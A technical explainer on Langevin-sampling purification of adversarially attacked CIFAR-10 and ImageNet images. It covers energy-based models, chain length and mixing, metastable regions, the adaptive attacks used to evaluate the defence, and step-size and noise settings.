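# Chain length, mixing and loss of class information in Langevin purification

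## How Langevin sampling is used to clean an attacked image

Purification defends an image classifier by transforming each input before classification to remove an attacker's changes. Langevin purification does this by random sampling. It makes many small, noisy changes to the image, guided by a separate model of what natural images look like, and the classifier then labels the result. The main alternative is adversarial training, in which developers train the classifier itself on attacked images. Purification doesn't change the classifier, so it can protect an existing network, even one trained without attacks in mind.

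### Adversarial perturbations

An adversarial perturbation is a small, bounded change to an image that an attacker chooses in order to make a classifier err. Much of the work on Langevin purification uses CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes such as frog, ship and truck. Each pixel has three colour values from 0 to 255, and the usual bound, written 8/255, lets the attacker change each value by up to 8, which people rarely notice. A naturally trained classifier, meaning one trained only on ordinary images, labels about 95% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly before an attack of this size and about 0% after it.

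A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, which helps explain the collapse. The attacker uses the classifier's gradient to find which way to shift each value to raise a wrong class's score, then shifts them all at once. Each shift has almost no effect alone, but together they raise the score a great deal. Random noise of the same size has much less effect because its changes mostly cancel out.

Researchers still disagree about why ordinary training leaves classifiers so sensitive. An influential 2019 account, on which *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) builds, attributes this to "non-robust features", which are patterns that predict the class on clean data but do not survive small perturbations. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) traces at least part of the sensitivity to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has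 neurons, so the features interfere with one another. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) treats superposition as a sufficient but not necessary cause, alongside older explanations such as flawed decision boundaries and the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. Whichever explanation is right, purification only requires the attacker's pattern to be more fragile than the underlying image.

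### Energy and the Langevin update

The guide in Langevin purification is an energy-based model (EBM), a neural network U that takes an image x and returns a single number, the energy of that image. Low energy means high probability:

$$p(x) = \frac{\exp(-U(x))}{Z}$$

Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Nobody can compute it for a model of this kind, since it is an integral over every possible image. The sampler doesn't need Z because it uses only the gradient of log p(x), which equals −∇U(x) and doesn't depend on Z.

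One Langevin update turns the current image X_k into the next one:

$$X_{k+1} = X_k - \frac{\tau^2}{2}\nabla U(X_k) + \tau Z_k$$

Here τ is the step size, and Z_k is Gaussian noise drawn anew at each step, independently for each colour value in the image. Z_k is unrelated to the constant Z.

The gradient term shifts the image towards lower energy, which in a well-trained model means away from unnatural speckle and towards the edges and textures found in photographs. The noise term adds faint new grain to the whole image. Noise alone would slowly turn the image into static, while the gradient alone would make it settle at the nearest energy minimum. Nijkamp, Hill and colleagues (2019) describe the same two extremes in *On the Anatomy of MCMC-Based Maximum Likelihood Learning of Energy-Based Models*, where the updates amount to gradient descent when the gradient is very large and to a random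 walk when it is very small. A useful sampler operates between these extremes, so that each update both disturbs the image and repairs it.

Repeated updates from one starting image produce a chain, and the number of updates before classification is the chain length, K. Each image in the chain depends only on the previous image and fresh noise, so any information the chain retains about the starting image must be in the current image.

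### From attacked image to label

Suppose an attacker has altered a photograph of a frog so that the classifier labels it "truck". The defender does not know whether anyone has tampered with the picture, so they treat every input the same way.

The defender first makes H copies of the image, called replicates. Each copy then goes through K Langevin updates with its own noise, so the copies begin identical and drift apart. After a handful of updates they all still look like the input. After many more, if the model is good, they look like slightly different photographs of a frog, although a few may have drifted far enough to pass for a toad-coloured bird or a cat. The classifier, unchanged, scores every copy for all ten classes. The defender averages those scores and reports the class with the highest average:

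$$F_H(x) = \frac{f(\hat{x}_1) + f(\hat{x}_2) + \cdots + f(\hat{x}_H)}{H}$$

Here f is the classifier's vector of class scores and x̂_h is the h-th purified copy. The average is an estimate of what infinitely many chains would give. With a single chain, the same picture can receive one label now and another a minute later.

### Accuracy and the attacks behind it

Purification can lower accuracy even when there is no attacker, because the chain alters clean images too. Natural accuracy, which is the accuracy of the whole defence, including purification, on unattacked images, measures this effect. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, used 510 CIFAR-10 images on which the classifier alone scored 95.1%. Adding a 1,500-update Langevin defence with 50 chains per image reduced natural accuracy to 84.5%, a drop equal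 to about one image in ten.

Robust accuracy is the accuracy of the whole defence on attacked images. The number means little without the name of the attack, since a defence can hold against a clumsy attacker and fail against a careful one. Three attacks recur in this literature:

- A base-classifier attack uses the gradient of the undefended classifier and ignores purification altogether. It tests whether the chain can erase a perturbation that the attacker never designed to survive a chain.
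- A BPDA+EOT attack runs the real purification but, when computing gradients, treats it as the identity, as though the purified image were the input itself. (The letters stand for "backward pass differentiable approximation" and "expectation over transformation".) It averages over several chains, so that the attacker does not tune the perturbation to one accidental draw of noise.
- A full-gradient attack computes the exact gradient through every Langevin update. The attacker learns how a change to the input carries through the whole chain to the classifier's output, and can look for perturbations that survive the trip.

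For years, evaluators could not run the full-gradient attack on long chains, because the ordinary way of computing the gradient stores every intermediate image and its calculations in memory. They used BPDA+EOT instead. Du and colleagues tested both attacks on the same 1,500-update defence and measured robust accuracies more than forty percentage points apart.

### Convergent and non-convergent models

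Only some EBMs can guide a long chain. Training lowers the energy of real photographs and raises the energy of images that Langevin chains draw from the current model. These training chains are usually short, and if they stop well before they settle, training shapes the energy only along the path they take. The resulting non-convergent model produces realistic samples at about the chain length used in training, but further updates make them oversaturated, with garish, unrealistic colours that have very low energy under the model. Nijkamp and colleagues found this defect in every earlier model of the type that they examined. It had gone unnoticed because people looked only at the early samples. *Learning Non-Convergent Non-Persistent Short-Run MCMC Toward Energy-Based Model* (Nijkamp, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) accepts the defect in order to generate images with less computation, and describes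 the outcome as "a wrong sampler of a wrong model". A convergent model, whose samples stay realistic after very many updates, requires enough Langevin noise during training and chains that run long enough, or start close enough to realistic images, to settle. Purification needs this stability because the classifier receives the last image of the chain. The classifier was trained on ordinary photographs, so if the image is badly oversaturated by update 1,500, the label is a guess whether or not the perturbation has gone. Strictly, the samples need to stay realistic only until the classifier receives them. Hill, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *EBM Life Cycle*, therefore trained defensive models that are stable for a few thousand updates and not necessarily beyond.

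### From ten updates to 1,500

The first purifiers of this kind ran very short chains. In *Implicit Generation and Modeling with Energy-Based Models*, Du and Mordatch (2019) trained an EBM that could condition on each CIFAR-10 class. To classify an image, they ran 10 updates from it under each class, limiting how far the image could move, and picked the class with the lowest final energy. The model resisted attack without adversarial training, but its accuracy was only 49.6% before any attack. They also noticed that many sampling steps made images more saturated, which left little reason to try a longer chain with that model.

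Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, avoided the weak classifier by computing an energy from the class scores of a standard network and training the network as a classifier and an energy model at once. It reached 92.9% on unattacked CIFAR-10. They argued that an attacked image is close to a real one in pixel distance but need not have high probability under the model, so a few updates should move it to a more probable image nearby and undo the attack. They compared 0, 1 and 10 updates and gave the attacker gradients through the sampling, which the attack reported by Du and Mordatch had lacked. Robustness rose with the number of updates, but it was already well above that of an ordinary classifier at 0 updates, so some of the gain came from the training rather than the cleaning. Grathwohl and colleagues expected longer chains to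 do better still but lacked the compute to attack them.

Srinivasan, Marban and colleagues developed a parallel defence, MALADE, which uses a corrected form of Langevin sampling to move attacked images towards high-density regions of the data. They emphasise randomness more, because an attacker cannot target a particular output if the sampler's outputs vary widely. Attackers counter this by averaging over many chains, which is why the stronger attacks above include that step.

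Hill, Mitchell and Zhu (2021) increased the chain length to 1,500 updates in *Stochastic Security*. They used an EBM whose samples stayed realistic over long chains to protect a separate, naturally trained classifier that had no part in the sampling. They also had a different reason for sampling. Ten updates can at best move an image to a more probable one nearby, whereas 1,500 are supposed to remove the image's dependence on its exact starting pixels, including the perturbation. *Adversarial purification with Score-based generative models* (2021), a follow-up that replaced the EBM with a different kind of generative model, identifies the long sampling run as the key to that success.

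The chain must run long enough to remove the attacker's perturbation but stop before it erases the image's class information, because Langevin sampling gradually removes both. At K = 0 steps, the classifier receives the attacked image unchanged, and robust accuracy is about 0%. As K grows without limit, the chain's distribution approaches one that is the same for every starting image, a process called mixing. Every input then gets the same average scores and so the same label, which is correct for one in ten images on a test set with ten equally large classes, whether or not the images were attacked.

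A useful defence must run the chain long enough to remove the perturbation but not so long that it loses the class, which is possible only if the perturbation fades first. *Stochastic Security* is based on the hope that chains are "memoryless" enough to drop the attack, yet "metastable", meaning that they stay among similar-looking images for a long time. Hill and colleagues later put the workable range at roughly 1,000 to 3,000 updates.

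## Why the same chain forgets first the perturbation and later the class

Full mixing erases the class along with the perturbation, so the defence needs a chain that has only partly mixed. Hill, Mitchell and Zhu set out the theory of such chains in an appendix to *Stochastic Security*. Whether partial mixing helps depends on the shape of the energy function.

### Mixing within a region and between regions

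The energy is like a landscape of valleys and ridges. Langevin noise often carries an image over a low ridge but very rarely over a high one. A metastable region is a low-energy area with only low ridges inside it and high ones around it, so a chain mixes quickly there but seldom leaves. Hill, Mitchell and Zhu take the idea from a 2006 paper by Anton Bovier and Frank den Hollander.

Suppose a chain has mixed within its region but has not had time to leave it. The output then depends on the starting image in only one way, through the region the chain settled in. Write w_r(x) for the probability that a chain from x settles in region r, and π_r for the distribution of images within that region. The distribution of the output is roughly

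$$P(X_K \in \cdot \mid X_0 = x) \approx \sum_r w_r(x)\,\pi_r$$

Once the chain has mixed within each region, its output depends on the image's thousands of colour values only through a short list of probabilities, one for each region. A perturbation that doesn't change these probabilities has no effect on the output. If a perturbation pushes the image over a ridge into another region, further mixing there won't undo the damage. Purification therefore gives little protection to an image near the edge of its region, and an attacker can look for such edges.

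The mathematics of metastability explains why the two kinds of mixing run at such different speeds. Berglund (2011), in *Kramers' law*, reviews it for the continuous-time version of the chain, in which K updates take a time t = Kτ²/2. The probability density of reaching image y from image x can be expanded as

$$p_t(y \mid x) = p(y)\Big[1 + \sum_{k \ge 1} e^{-\mu_k t}\,\psi_k(x)\,\psi_k(y)\Big]$$

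Each ψ_k is a fixed function over image space, and μ_k is the rate at which its term decays. In a landscape with n deep valleys, n − 1 of these rates are extremely small and the rest are much larger. Each small rate is close to one divided by the mean time to cross between valleys. Bovier, Eckhoff, Gayrard and Klein also proved that the ψ_k with small rates closely match the probability of reaching one valley before another, which is nearly constant inside each valley.

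If an image x and its attacked version x + δ lie in the same valley, every slow function has almost the same value at both. They differ mainly in the fast terms, which vanish first, so the chain forgets the perturbation before the class. Images of a frog and a truck in different valleys also differ in the slow terms, which last until chains begin to cross the ridges.

### Whether the regions match the classes

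All this helps a classifier only if valleys correspond to classes. Hill, Mitchell and Zhu state that long-run samples get the right label when the model's metastable regions line up with the class boundaries that the classifier has learned. Nothing in the training enforces this alignment. The EBM learns from unlabelled photographs and the classifier learns separately from labelled ones, so any agreement must arise because pictures of the same thing tend to look alike.

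A class can cover several regions without harm, since a chain that moves from one frog region to another still ends on a frog. But a region that contains both cats and dogs is a problem, because once the chain has mixed inside it, its output no longer depends on whether it started from a cat or a dog.

*Stochastic Security* says its experiments show that alignment "naturally occurs" for convergent models and naturally trained classifiers, but the experiments measured accuracy and did not map any regions. After 1,500 updates, the classifier still correctly labelled 84% of unattacked images from CIFAR-10, 92% from the house-number set SVHN and 52% from CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. Alignment would produce good accuracy, but so would a chain that had hardly moved, since a picture that has barely changed keeps its label wherever the regions lie. The second explanation is plausible because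 Hill, Mitchell and Zhu report that their samples kept some dependence on the starting image at every chain length they could feasibly run.

Hill, Nijkamp and Zhu (2018) provide more direct evidence in *Building a Telescope to Look Into High-Dimensional Image Spaces*, where they mapped the metastable regions of learned image energies. They picked two energy minima, started a chain at one, and added a constant pull towards the other. They counted the two minima as one region if a weak pull brought the chain across, and inferred an energy ridge between them if the chain stalled.

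They applied this to a model of the handwritten digits 0 to 3, shrunk to 16 by 16 pixels. The digits 0 and 3 had one region each, 1 had two, depending on which way it leaned, and 2 had three. Most regions contained a single digit, along with many noisy images. Two other regions were stable but did not represent digits, and a chain that settled in one of them would give the classifier an image with no correct label.

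For four digits, the regions were mostly finer than the classes, which is a harmless kind of mismatch. Photographs of cats and dogs are a very different case. The digit images have only 256 pixel values, against 3,072 for CIFAR-10, and their classes are easy to tell apart. The team also learned the energy with a different sampler, which redraws one pixel at a time, because the landscapes learned with Langevin sampling were too defective to map.

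The 2018 project also suggests where alignment would fail. Hill and colleagues conjectured that a region is more stable when people can more easily tell its images from others. When they mapped patches of ivy photographed at four scales, patches with distinct leaf shapes formed most of the regions, while texture-like patches formed regions with little internal structure. If the conjecture holds for photographs in general, a chain should keep "ship" and "frog" apart for much longer than two classes that differ in a small detail.

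Hill and colleagues also found that even the supposedly short mixing time within a region was far too long to simulate efficiently. This ruled out the obvious test of whether two minima share a region, which is to start a chain at each and wait for the chains to meet. Their models and sampler differ from those of the later defence, so the result doesn't transfer directly, but it is a reason to doubt that 1,500 updates complete the fast mixing within a region, even if the slow mixing between regions has barely begun.

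### What a chain can only lose

Two inequalities hold for every such chain, however good or bad its energy. The first concerns the perturbation. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference in the probabilities they give to any one event. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. Let D_K be the distance between the outputs of a K-update chain from x and one from x + δ. Then

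$$D_{K+1} \le D_K$$

If an output image from step K is equally likely to have come from either start, the best strategy for guessing which start produced it succeeds with probability (1 + D_K)/2. Anyone who has that image can run the next update themselves, so the image from step K + 1 cannot help them guess better, and D_K cannot increase with K.

If the defender averages class probabilities, which lie between 0 and 1, over very many chains, the attack can shift each average by at most D_K, so a small D_K limits the attack's effect. Hill, Mitchell and Zhu average the classifier's raw scores, which have no fixed range, so the bound does not carry over directly to their defence. A large D_K does not prove that the attack works, since the remaining difference may not affect the classifier's output. But an attack that changes the label does show that the two output distributions still differ.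 An exact-gradient attack by Du and colleagues did this to a 1,500-update defence, cutting its accuracy from 85.7% to 6.1%.

The second inequality concerns the class. Let Y be the true label, and let A_K be the accuracy of the best possible rule for recovering Y from the image at step K, given full knowledge of the chain and the data. By the same argument as before, A_{K+1} ≤ A_K. This is the data-processing inequality, usually stated for mutual information, which measures in bits how much one quantity reveals about another and is zero only when the two are independent. *On Independent Samples Along the Langevin Diffusion and the Unadjusted Langevin Algorithm* (Liang, Mitra and Wibisono, 2024) gives a version for a chain and any of its earlier states. The class label can replace the earlier state because it influences the chain only through the starting image.

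Purification can help a real classifier even though no rule can recover the class better after the chain than before it. The inequality limits the best possible rule, and a real classifier performs far below that limit. People still see a frog in the attacked picture, so the class information is there, but the classifier misclassifies it. The chain can put the remaining information into a form that the classifier classifies correctly.

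In a toy example with assumed numbers, there are two equally common classes, and each image has a shape and a texture. The shape matches the class 95% of the time, and the attacker cannot alter it. The texture matches the class 99% of the time, independently of the shape once the class is fixed, but the attacker can swap it for the other texture. A classifier that uses only texture scores 99% on clean images and 1% on attacked ones.

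If purification now discards the texture and draws a new one, choosing each texture as often as it occurs with that shape in ordinary images, the texture-reading classifier scores about 90% on both clean and attacked images. That is a loss of 9 points on clean images and a gain of 89 points under attack. The best possible accuracy on clean images drops from 99% to 95% because the original texture is gone. The new texture adds no information about the particular image beyond what the shape already provides. The purifier contributes general knowledge of which textures go with which shapes.

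Langevin purification aims for the same exchange but doesn't cleanly separate shape from texture. In *Stochastic Security*, it raised accuracy from 0% to 79% against an attack on the undefended classifier, without adding information about any image.

Neither inequality gives a speed or implies that the chain forgets the perturbation before the class. Standard results on mixing time don't establish when a chain has forgotten its start either. *Tail-Sensitive KL and Rényi Convergence of Unadjusted Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* (2026) explains that mixing bounds compare the distribution at a given step with the final one, whereas independence between two steps depends on their joint distribution. If a chain for a perfect image model starts from a randomly chosen real photograph, the distribution of images is already correct at step 0, even though the image is identical to the input. Realistic samples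 after 1,500 updates therefore show that the model is convergent, but they don't show that the chain has lost the attacker's pattern.

Liang and colleagues do supply a rate, for a much simpler landscape. Suppose the energy is a single smooth bowl that curves upwards in every direction, with curvature at least α, and suppose the step size is small enough for the steepest direction. Then the mutual information between the starting image and the image at step K satisfies

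$$I(X_0; X_K) \le \frac{\alpha\,\gamma^{2K}}{1-\gamma^{2K}}\,\mathrm{Var}(X_0), \qquad \gamma = 1 - \frac{\tau^2\alpha}{2}$$

where Var(X_0) is the average squared distance of starting images from their mean. The information decays exponentially, and the flattest direction sets the pace.

### An illustration with assumed values

The numbers below show the effect of that flattest direction. The settings τ = 0.01 and K = 1,500 come from *Stochastic Security*. The curvatures and barrier heights are illustrative assumptions, not measurements of any network.

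Near the bottom of a valley, the energy along one direction is roughly λu²/2, where u is the distance from the bottom and λ is the curvature. Start one chain at x and another at x + δ and give both the same noise. The noise cancels in the difference between them, and each update multiplies the displacement by 1 − τ²λ/2. The displacement therefore shrinks by a factor e, about 2.7, in

$$\frac{2}{\tau^2\lambda}\ \text{updates}$$

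This takes 20 updates in a stiff direction with λ = 1,000, but 2,000 in a soft direction with λ = 10, which is longer than the whole chain.

Decay by a factor of e may fall well short of erasing a perturbation. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, an attacker who shifts all 3,072 values by the full 8/255 moves the image a distance of about 1.74. In the worst case, the entire shift lies along a single direction. Each chain's position in that direction follows a bell curve, so D_K has an exact formula. If the shift is in the stiff direction, D_K falls to 1% after about 150 updates. If it is in the soft direction, D_K is still 86% after 1,500 updates, and an ideal observer could tell the attacked start from the clean one 93% of the time. D_K then reaches 1% only after about 10,800 updates.

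The direction of the attack therefore matters as much as its size. The older argument that sampling moves an attacked image to a more probable one relies on a difference in energy, which Hill, Mitchell and Zhu found to be marginal in *Stochastic Security*. In the quadratic picture, a shift of 1.74 raises the energy by about 1,500 in the stiff direction but by only 15 in the soft one. We would expect a marginal rise from a perturbation in a soft direction, where the chain corrects it slowly. An attacker who knows the chain would prefer that direction.

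The other clock is the time to escape. In one dimension, the Eyring–Kramers formula gives the mean time to get from the bottom of one valley, x\*, over the top of the ridge, z\*, and into the next valley. In the form that Berglund uses, with the noise level that matches the Langevin update here,

$$T \approx \frac{2\pi}{\sqrt{U''(x^*)\,|U''(z^*)|}}\;e^{\,U(z^*)-U(x^*)}$$

Dividing T by τ²/2 converts it into updates. The curvatures enter only through a square root, but the barrier height sits in an exponent. Exit times are also close to exponentially distributed when the barrier is high, so the share of chains that have left after K updates is about 1 − exp(−K/mean). With a curvature of 1,000 at both the bottom and the top:

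| Barrier height | Mean exit time | Left by 1,500 updates | Left by 10,800 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | about 18,650 updates | 8% | 44% |
| 8 | about 375,000 updates | 0.4% | 3% |

If the perturbation lies only in stiff directions, the chain could stop after a few hundred updates with either barrier, with the perturbation gone and nearly every copy still in its valley. If the perturbation lies in the soft direction and the barrier is 5, 44% of copies have crossed into another valley by the time the chain has erased the perturbation, and some of those will have changed class. With a barrier of 8, a chain of 10,800 updates would still work, but it would take about seven times as much computation as the published defence.

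A usable range of chain lengths therefore exists only if the slowest direction that the perturbation occupies relaxes before escape becomes likely. The step size does not affect this comparison, since both times are proportional to 1/τ². The condition is stricter than a defence needs, because it requires near-complete erasure of the perturbation. A classifier may recover its accuracy sooner, once accumulated noise has masked the pattern, and chaotic dynamics may make the attacker's gradients less useful.

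### What the theorems do not cover

The Eyring–Kramers formula is a low-noise approximation that was not fully proved in many dimensions until 2004. A Langevin purifier runs at a fixed noise level, so the formula is reliable when barriers are high compared with 1. At a barrier of 5, it gives a rough estimate.

A bigger difficulty is that in many dimensions, as Berglund sets out, the exit time also depends on the curvatures in all the other directions, at the bottom and at the pass. A narrow pass is harder to find than a broad one of the same height. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,071 other directions. If the curvature in each were 1% higher at the pass than at the bottom, the formula's mean exit time would grow by a factor of more than four million. If it were 1% lower, the time would shrink by about as much. We can therefore infer very little from barrier height alone about how long an image network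 holds a class. The digit maps fit this, since Hill and colleagues found regions in 2018 that stayed separate under their test although only shallow barriers divided them.

The formula also needs a smooth energy with well-defined curvatures. Many image networks use rectified linear units, which make the network's output a function made of linear pieces. Hill and colleagues showed that their energy, which adds a quadratic term to such a network, curves upwards in every direction within each piece. A pass has to curve downwards in one direction, so in such a model it can only lie on a boundary between pieces, where second derivatives don't exist. The curvatures in the illustration can at best describe the landscape averaged over many pieces.

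Other theoretical work is closer to purification because it studies chains that start from data and stop early. Koehler and Vuong (2023), in *Sampling Multimodal Distributions with the Vanilla Score*, studied mixtures of several smooth, single-peaked components. They proved that Langevin chains started from a set of real samples and stopped at a suitable time closely reproduce the whole distribution, provided the learned gradient is accurate on average over the data. Running the chains until they fully mix can fail, because small errors in the learned gradient can give the components the wrong weights.

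Koehler and Vuong describe their result as a kind of metastability statement, and their proof follows the two time scales. The proof merges components that overlap a good deal into one piece, in which the chain mixes, and keeps components that barely overlap separate. A chain started from a typical sample stays in its own piece for the time required, so each piece ends up with the right share of chains. Koehler and Vuong also simulated a mixture of two Gaussians in 32 dimensions. After a moderate time the chains had mixed within their own component, and after a long time some had crossed the nearly empty space between the two.

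This result is probably the nearest thing to a proof that a Langevin chain can lose detail and keep the group. Some of its assumptions fail for an attacked photograph or are hard to check. Each component must be strongly single-peaked, and nobody knows whether "all pictures of frogs" splits into a manageable number of such components. The required running time grows at least exponentially with that number. The result also requires the gradient to be accurate only on average over real data, so the gradient can have large errors at the unusual images an attacker looks for.

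The most serious gap concerns the starting points. Koehler and Vuong show that a chain can fail even from a reasonable start. In a high-dimensional mixture of two spherical Gaussians with the same centre, one with twice the variance of the other, nearly all the samples lie on two thin shells. A chain that starts from the shared centre settles on the inner shell and takes exponentially long to reach the outer one. Chains that start from random samples avoid this because about half of them begin on each shell. Koehler and Vuong's theorem holds with high probability over such random samples, but an attacker searches the neighbourhood of a photograph for a starting point from which the chain goes wrong.

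## Noise strength and step size

How fast a chain loses information about its starting point depends on the energy landscape, which training fixes, and on the step size τ and the number of updates K, which the defender sets. The number of updates means little without the step size, because an update can be large or tiny.

### Simulated time and accumulated noise

In the continuous-time version of the chain, K updates cover a time of Kτ²/2. They also add independent noise to every colour value, and because the variances add up, the total noise has a standard deviation of τ√K. Both quantities depend on K and τ only through Kτ², so a defender who halves the step size needs four times as many updates to simulate the same time.

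The first row below gives the settings of *Stochastic Security*. The other two come from Hill and colleagues. In 2022 they extended the defence to ImageNet, a much larger and more varied set of photographs, and trained a separate model to generate images.

| Sampler | Step size τ | Updates K | Simulated time | Noise per colour value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 defence, 2021 | 0.01 | 1,500 | 0.075 | 0.39 |
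| ImageNet defence, 2022 | 0.02 | 200 | 0.040 | 0.28 |
| CIFAR-10 image generation, 2022 | 0.005 | 350 | 0.0044 | 0.094 |

Step counts can overstate or understate differences in simulated time. The CIFAR-10 defence takes 7.5 times as many steps as the ImageNet defence but simulates less than twice as much time. It takes about four times as many steps as the image generator but simulates 17 times as much time. Hill and colleagues give 1,500 steps for their CIFAR-10 defence in the text and 2,000 in their parameter tables, both with a step size of 0.01. Using 2,000 steps would raise the simulated time to 0.1 and the noise to 0.45.

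Simulated time is a fair basis for comparing chains only if they run on the same energy function, because a chain on a steeper energy landscape loses more class information in the same time.

### Noise alone does not hide the attack

On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, accumulated noise of 0.39 equals about 99 of the 255 brightness levels, while the attacker may shift each value by at most 8. The noise therefore hides the attack on any single colour value. But the attack follows a fixed pattern across all 3,072 values, and someone who knows the pattern can add up the faint evidence from each. The whole perturbation has a length of about 1.74, which is 4.5 times the noise along that direction, still 0.39.

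Suppose the energy were completely flat, so that the chains were pure random walks. The outputs from the clean and the attacked image would then follow two Gaussian distributions of equal spread, with centres 1.74 apart. The total variation distance between them is

$$D_K = 2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert}{2\tau\sqrt{K}}\right) - 1 \approx 0.975$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. An ideal observer would name the right starting image 98.8% of the time. Lowering D_K to 0.1 by noise alone would take about 479,000 updates, and by then the noise on each colour value would be nearly seven times the full range from black to white.

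The ImageNet attack has a tighter bound, 2/255, but the noise hides it even less. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, so a perturbation that changes each value by the full 2/255 has a length of 3.04, almost 11 times the accumulated noise.

These figures assume that the sampler uses the 0-to-1 pixel scale that Hill, Mitchell and Zhu state in *Stochastic Security*. An earlier model by Nijkamp and colleagues, including Hill and Zhu, used pixel values from −1 to 1. If the 2021 sampler rescales images in the same way, an 8/255 attack becomes twice as long while the noise stays the same. Their ratio then rises to 9, and the ideal observer would err about once in 280,000 tries. On either scale, most of the purification has to come from the energy gradient.

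How far the updates lower D_K depends on the direction of the attack. In the earlier illustration, with pixels from 0 to 1, D_K was still 0.86 after 1,500 updates when the curvature along the perturbation was 10, but only 0.115 when it was 50. In a well-fitted model, a curvature of 50 means that natural images vary by about 0.14 along that direction, so a shift of 1.74 is far outside the normal range and the gradient removes nearly all of it.

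### Changing the noise without changing the gradient

Hill, Mitchell and Zhu tested the balance between the two forces by multiplying only the noise term by a factor η:

$$X_{k+1} = X_k - \frac{\tau^2}{2}\nabla U(X_k) + \eta\,\tau Z_k$$

Their defence uses η = 1. Lower values gave oversaturated images, and higher values gave noisy ones.

When the step size is small, the chain approaches a distribution proportional to exp(−U(x)/η²), so η² acts as a temperature. Setting η to 0.5 raises every probability to the fourth power before rescaling, which concentrates the chain on the images with the lowest energy. Even under a good model, those images are not typical photographs. In a quadratic valley with 3,072 dimensions, typical samples at η = 1 lie about 1,536 energy units above the bottom, or half a unit per dimension. At η = 0.9 they lie only about 1,244 units above it, so reducing the noise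 by one tenth takes the chain well outside the energy range of ordinary samples.

In the same sweep, Hill, Mitchell and Zhu measured the largest Lyapunov exponent, which describes how quickly two nearly identical chains separate when both receive exactly the same noise. If δ_k is the difference between the two images at step k, the exponent per update is

$$\Lambda = \lim_{K\to\infty}\frac{1}{K}\,\log\frac{\lVert\delta_K\rVert}{\lVert\delta_0\rVert}$$

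for a vanishingly small initial difference. A positive exponent means that the gap grows exponentially, which is the usual definition of chaos. If the exponent is zero or negative, the dynamics are ordered. The standard way to estimate it is to run two copies a tiny distance apart, record how far they separate, shrink the gap back to its original size, and repeat.

The change from order to chaos came just below η = 1, so the defence runs slightly on the chaotic side. A plausible reason for the change is that weak noise leaves the chain near the bottom of an energy valley, where the gradient pulls neighbouring images together, while stronger noise keeps pushing it onto slopes and ridges, where the gradient can send neighbouring images in different directions. Hill, Mitchell and Zhu regard the setting near the transition as a balance between gradient forces that form patterns and noise that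 breaks them up.

### How paths can diverge while the distribution forgets

A chain can be chaotic and still forget its starting image. The Lyapunov exponent compares two chains run with the same noise, and in a chaotic chain a tiny change to the starting image can then lead to a completely different final image. D_K compares the distributions of final images over all possible noise, so it can be small even when the two chains end far apart.

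Shuffling cards illustrates the difference. If two packs start in different orders and go through the same random shuffles, with the card in each position moving to the same new position in both packs, their orders will never match. But after enough shuffles, each pack is equally likely to be in any order, so someone who sees only one pack can't tell which it is.

The exponent therefore doesn't measure forgetting. In a single quadratic valley, two chains with the same noise steadily approach each other, so the exponent is negative, yet the chain still forgets its start. In a chaotic system without noise, paths may diverge widely, but the output is a fixed function of the input, so D_K can stay at 1 indefinitely. Divergence leads to lost information when the system also has randomness that an observer of the final image cannot undo.

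Hill, Mitchell and Zhu also concluded that chaos deprives an attacker of useful gradients. An attacker who averages over several chains wants to know how a small change to the input changes the average output. In a chaotic chain, the derivative along each path can become enormous and point in a different direction for each draw of noise. Averaging 20 paths reduces that scatter by a factor of only about 4.5, so the remaining scatter may still hide the much smaller effect on the average.

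The size of the exponent matters as well as its sign. Over 1,500 updates, an exponent of 0.001 per update would multiply a tiny difference by about 4.5, which an attacker could easily tolerate, while an exponent of 0.01 would multiply it by more than three million. Since the defence is just past the transition, an exponent closer to 0.001 is a real possibility.

The type of network complicates the argument further. Differentiating one update with respect to the current image gives

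$$\frac{\partial X_{k+1}}{\partial X_k} = I - \frac{\tau^2}{2}\nabla^2 U(X_k)$$

The original 2021 network uses leaky rectified linear units, which make the energy piecewise linear. Du and colleagues point out that its second derivative is therefore zero, so the exact gradient through the chain equals the BPDA gradient, which treats purification as the identity. Within a linear piece, an infinitesimal difference between the two copies stays the same size for any η. A positive measured exponent must then come from small but finite gaps, when the copies fall on opposite sides of a boundary between pieces and receive different gradients. The measured exponent may therefore depend on the gap size used.

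For that network, the exact derivative leaves out the jumps at the boundaries, and those jumps are what separate the paths. The derivative stays moderate in size, so exploding derivatives cannot be what defeats the attacker. An attacker might do better against a smooth network, whose derivatives reflect how the gradient changes from place to place, and Du and colleagues did use exact gradients to break a retrained smooth version of the defence.

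### Why the defence reuses the training noise

Hill, Mitchell and Zhu used a step size of 0.01 both to train their model and to purify images with it. In 2022, Hill and colleagues likewise kept the training step size for defence, at 0.01 for CIFAR-10 and 0.02 for ImageNet. Both groups kept the step size the same because the network learns how strong its gradient should be from the noise used in training.

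Nijkamp and colleagues tracked the average size of the energy gradient along training chains to show how noise strength affects training. With enough noise, the chain's images are constantly pushed away from realistic ones, and the network has to learn a gradient strong enough to bring them back. With too little noise, a chain that starts from photographs or earlier samples mostly moves toward lower energy and easily reaches images with lower energy than the photographs. Training then weakens the gradient, and the energy can become the same everywhere.

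Chains that start from pure static fail differently at low noise. The network adjusts its gradient so that the chain gets from static to a plausible image in exactly the number of updates available. Nijkamp and colleagues found that more updates did not improve mixing in these chains, because the network made each update proportionally smaller.

They also trained models on two-dimensional toy data whose narrowest direction had a standard deviation of 0.15. A step size of 0.125 gave an energy close to the true one, while a step size of 0.01 gave one far too sharply concentrated. The successful model also used five times as many updates per training step and started its chains from earlier samples, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of noise. But it agrees with their rule that the step size should roughly match the spread of the data in its narrowest direction. For 32-by-32 images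 with pixels from −1 to 1, they put the effective value at around 0.015.

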